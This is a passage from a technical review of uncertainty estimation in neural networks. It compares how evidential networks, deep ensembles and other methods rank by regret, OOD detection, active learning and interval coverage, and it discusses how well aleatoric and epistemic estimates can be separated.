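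The main experiments concern classification because measuring regret requires the true distribution of outcomes for each input, which Paplhám and colleagues approximated with repeated human labels. In CIFAR-10H, about 50 people labelled each of 10,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, and the share of votes for each kind serves as its true probability. With 50 votes, a true share of 70% has a sampling error of about 6 percentage points.

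They tested 14 methods by rejecting the most uncertain images first and measuring the average regret on the rest. A regret score of 0 means the images were rejected in a perfect order, and 1 means a random order. The table gives results for ten of the methods, with ranks among all 14 in brackets. The loss is the log loss (the NLL for classification). The unfamiliar images are similar photographs of other objects.

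| Method | Regret score (lower is better) | OOD detection | Accuracy in active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.15 (1) | 0.86 (5) | 80.7% (3) |
| SWAG | 0.25 (2) | 0.82 (11) | 79.8% (4) |
| SNGP | 0.37 (3) | 0.82 (12) | 73.1% (10) |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.38 (4) | 0.83 (9) | 62.3% (14) |
| Feature density | 0.44 (5) | 0.90 (2) | 67.3% (13) |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.46 (6) | 0.88 (3) | 81.5% (2) |
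| Laplace approximation | 0.48 (7) | 0.87 (4) | 77.5% (8) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.48 (8) | 0.90 (1) | 83.1% (1) |
| Dropout (10% of units) | 0.54 (10) | 0.83 (8) | 78.6% (5) |
| Natural posterior network | 1.86 (14) | 0.26 (14) | 72.5% (11) |

The deep ensemble ranked first of the 14 methods on detection and active learning but eighth on regret. Across all the methods, the ranking by regret had a correlation of 0.18 with both the detection ranking and the active learning ranking. Chance differences between training runs do not explain these low correlations, because the regret rankings from two sets of runs had a correlation of 0.93. The rankings by selective prediction and regret were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.96.

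The active-learning column reflects both which images each network picks and how well it learns from few labels. To separate the two, Paplhám and colleagues compared 31 ways of picking images for the same network. Higher accuracy correlated with lower average regret (0.76), but only weakly with how well the network's epistemic estimate ranked images by regret (0.17). They also used the true regret to pick images from seven other datasets. Ordinary uncertainty scores did better in 79 of 81 comparisons, so even a perfect estimate of regret can be a poor guide to which data to collect.

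### The evidential network's first place

The evidential network in this study is a classifier, not DER, and it outputs a Dirichlet distribution with one count per class. Its epistemic and aleatoric estimates had regret scores of 0.153 and 0.152, and their rank correlation was 0.999. The epistemic estimate therefore ordered the images well but added almost nothing to the aleatoric one.

The form of the output probably explains the similarity. Suppose the network starts with a count of 1 for each of ten classes and adds evidence to one class. With 90 units of evidence, the total count is 100 and the probability of that class is 91%. With 10 units, the total is 20 and the probability is 55%. If most images have evidence for only one class, the amount of that evidence determines both the total and how evenly the probabilities are spread, so both estimates rank the images in the same order.

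The evidential network's first place also depends on how Paplhám and colleagues measured regret. With a loss based on squared differences between probabilities, it fell to 13th. The score also adjusts for the size of the regret, so a network can do well if its regret is easy to rank, even when that regret is large. Without this adjustment, the evidential network came last, with an average regret of 0.81, compared with 0.14 for the deep ensemble. A user who needs good probabilities would therefore choose the ensemble.

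The type of training label also mattered. The evidential network had the best regret score on seven of eight other image datasets when each training image had one label, but on none when the networks learned from the full distribution of votes.

The experiment closest to regression used photographs of faces whose ages several people had guessed. The networks output a probability for each whole age from 0 to 100, and the loss was the absolute error in years. The evidential network ranked tenth of 14 on regret (0.72), although it was best at detecting photographs of unrelated objects and places (0.89). Dropout with half the units switched off ranked second here (0.49) and had the lowest regret overall. A high detection score for an evidential network is therefore weak evidence that its uncertainty tracks avoidable error.

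### Evidential networks as detectors

Shen and colleagues explain why evidential classifiers can detect unfamiliar images even though their epistemic estimates do not measure what the data leave unknown. Their theorem implies that training pushes the total count for every familiar image towards a fixed target, which is the number of classes plus 1/λ if each class starts with a count of 1. With ten classes, an image with no evidence has a total of 10, while the target is 20 for λ = 0.1 and 10,010 for λ = 0.0001.

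This is very similar to an older detection method based on energy, a score computed from the sum of a classifier's exponentiated outputs. That method trains the classifier to give low energy to familiar inputs and high energy to unfamiliar ones. An evidential network's total count serves the same purpose, since a higher count corresponds to lower energy.

To test this explanation, Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on CIFAR-10 with four values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, and measured how well the networks detected four kinds of unfamiliar images. Detection generally improved as λ became smaller. This makes sense because a smaller λ sets a higher target for evidence, which leaves more room between familiar and unfamiliar images. But the network then reports more evidence without having seen more data, which makes its output harder to interpret as a measure of ignorance.

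In another experiment, they trained the networks on increasingly large samples. Accuracy on held-out images rose, but the average epistemic uncertainty stayed nearly constant. The aleatoric estimate changed with λ, even though the label noise stayed the same.

The explanation is incomplete because the theorem covers neither DER nor images unlike the training images. Detection probably works when unfamiliar images lack the features that produce high counts, but nothing guarantees this.

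Shen and colleagues compared their remedy, bootstrap distillation, which learns from models trained on random subsets of the data, with six ordinary evidential methods and two that learn from other sets of models. On CIFAR-10 and the more difficult CIFAR-100, it was among the best for both OOD detection and selective prediction, and its epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew. An evidential network trained to match an ordinary ensemble did nearly as well, which suggests that much of the gain comes from comparing several models rather than from the random subsets. Malinin and colleagues' results on depth estimation, a regression task, are consistent with this, since their network trained to match an ensemble detected unfamiliar scenes much better than DER.

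### Two estimates, often one signal

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested Bayesian, evidential and single-network methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that no method produced a pair of estimates that each responded to only one source of uncertainty. *Position* reports that the rank correlations between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates there ranged from 0.8 to 0.999. The two estimates performed about equally well at detecting unfamiliar images and at predicting disagreement between human labellers.

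The regret study shows the same overlap. On CIFAR-10H, the aleatoric estimate ranked inputs by regret better than the epistemic estimate did for 13 of the 14 methods, although the epistemic estimate is the one meant to predict regret. The exception was the feature-density method.

There is less direct evidence for regression. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) trained networks on 1,000 noisy points from the curve x sin x, with x between 0 and 10, and examined their estimates up to x = 15. The noise grew with x, and its standard deviation was about one and a half times as large at 15 as at 10. The aleatoric estimates from an ensemble of five networks and from Flipout, a form of variational inference, stayed constant beyond the training range, while a single network's estimate kept rising, as the noise did. Dropout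 overestimated epistemic uncertainty inside the training range.

The constant estimates are wrong, but they are not evidence that the methods failed to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The data end at x = 10, so the continued growth of the noise could not be learned from the data, and the single network's extrapolation may have been right by luck. The experiment does show that aleatoric estimates are not reliable where epistemic uncertainty is high.

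Changing the loss to beta-NLL also changed the epistemic estimates, although beta-NLL was designed to improve the fit of the mean and the noise estimate. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty beyond the training range increased, while Flipout's decreased. On photographs of facial expressions, Flipout gave zero epistemic uncertainty for every example that Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori examined. They attribute this to the way Flipout reduces random variation during training. A more likely cause is that they had disabled the prior, which normally keeps the weights' standard deviations above zero.

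In 2025, Van Katwyk and Bergen scored the aleatoric and epistemic estimates separately on indoor depth images. For a Gaussian network with dropout, the average interval width was 5.38 using the aleatoric estimate and 0.035 using the epistemic one. For an ensemble of five networks, the widths were 5.93 and 0.061. In both cases the epistemic part was so small that a test of the total uncertainty would hardly test it. These widths should be read with some caution, because the intervals reported for the total were narrower than the aleatoric ones, which is impossible if the total is the sum of the two variances.

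Van Katwyk and Bergen did not report how strongly the two estimates were correlated. They observed that the aleatoric maps of the ordinary networks closely resembled the predicted depth, and suspected that these networks had not learned the noise properly. But part of the resemblance could reflect real noise, since depth sensors are usually less precise at larger distances.

### When the estimates should be correlated

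Simulations by Wizgall and colleagues showed that a high correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates is not always a fault. Suppose two concrete mixes have noise variances of 4 and 16, and a laboratory has tested 100 specimens of each. The variances of their estimated mean strengths, which measure epistemic uncertainty, are 0.04 and 0.16, so the noisier mix correctly has more of both kinds of uncertainty. If the laboratory has only 25 specimens of the noisier mix, its epistemic variance rises to 0.64. But with 1,600 specimens, it falls to 0.01, below the other mix's 0.04. A method whose two estimates always rise and fall together gets this last case wrong.

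Paplhám and colleagues make this argument against using the correlation alone as a test. In their CIFAR-10H data, the rank correlation between the true noise and the regret was 0.87. The deep ensemble's two estimates had a lower correlation, 0.77, which is no sign of excessive overlap. The evidential network's estimates had a correlation of 0.999, which is harder to justify because it is well above 0.87.

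The true correlation was usually much lower on other data. On the eight other image datasets, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.68 for networks trained on one label per image, and from −0.16 to 0.62 for networks trained on all the votes. It was about 0.1 for facial age. Correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 would be too high on most of these datasets. Nobody has measured the true correlation for the ImageNet benchmark, so part of the overlap there may be correct.

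A more useful check is whether having two estimates improves a decision. Paplhám and colleagues looked for the best way to reject images when a user wants both low total error and low regret. In theory, the ideal rule ranks images by a weighted sum of the true noise and the true regret, with weights that depend on the user's priorities. On two datasets, total error and regret ranked the images quite differently, so separate estimates should have helped. But the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates was typically only 4% closer to the ideal than its best single estimate on one dataset and 9% closer on the other, even though the weights were chosen using the test answers, which favoured the sum.

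### From a good ranking to reliable intervals

A method can detect every unfamiliar input and still be badly overconfident in its predictions for them. Suppose a network predicts a standard deviation of 1 for all familiar inputs and 1.5 for all unfamiliar ones, which gives it a perfect detection score. If the errors on unfamiliar inputs have a standard deviation of 5, the network's 90% intervals for those inputs extend about 2.5 units either side of the prediction and cover about 38% of the true values.

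OOD detection is most useful to someone who can withhold predictions, because the width of an interval doesn't matter if no interval is given. Even then, a good test result applies only to the kind of unfamiliar input tested. Telling photographs of faces from landscapes is much easier than recognising the heart scans on which a model will fail. In the benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues, rejecting scans with unusual features hardly improved coverage.

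Standard image tests also cannot show whether a classifier is calibrated on unfamiliar images, because many of these images belong to none of its classes and so have no correct answer. Unfamiliar inputs in regression usually do have true values, so researchers can measure coverage on them directly, and a detection score is a poor substitute for that measurement.

Good selective prediction on familiar data does not guarantee a low error after the data changes either. If a sensor ages but its readings stay in the usual range, the model makes predictions as often as before while its errors grow.

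Active learning can help under a shift because it brings in new labels. If the pool contains inputs from the new conditions, labelling them can improve the predictions there and show how large the errors are. However, a sample of only the most uncertain inputs misrepresents the typical error, so the user also needs labels for some randomly chosen inputs to set the width of the intervals.
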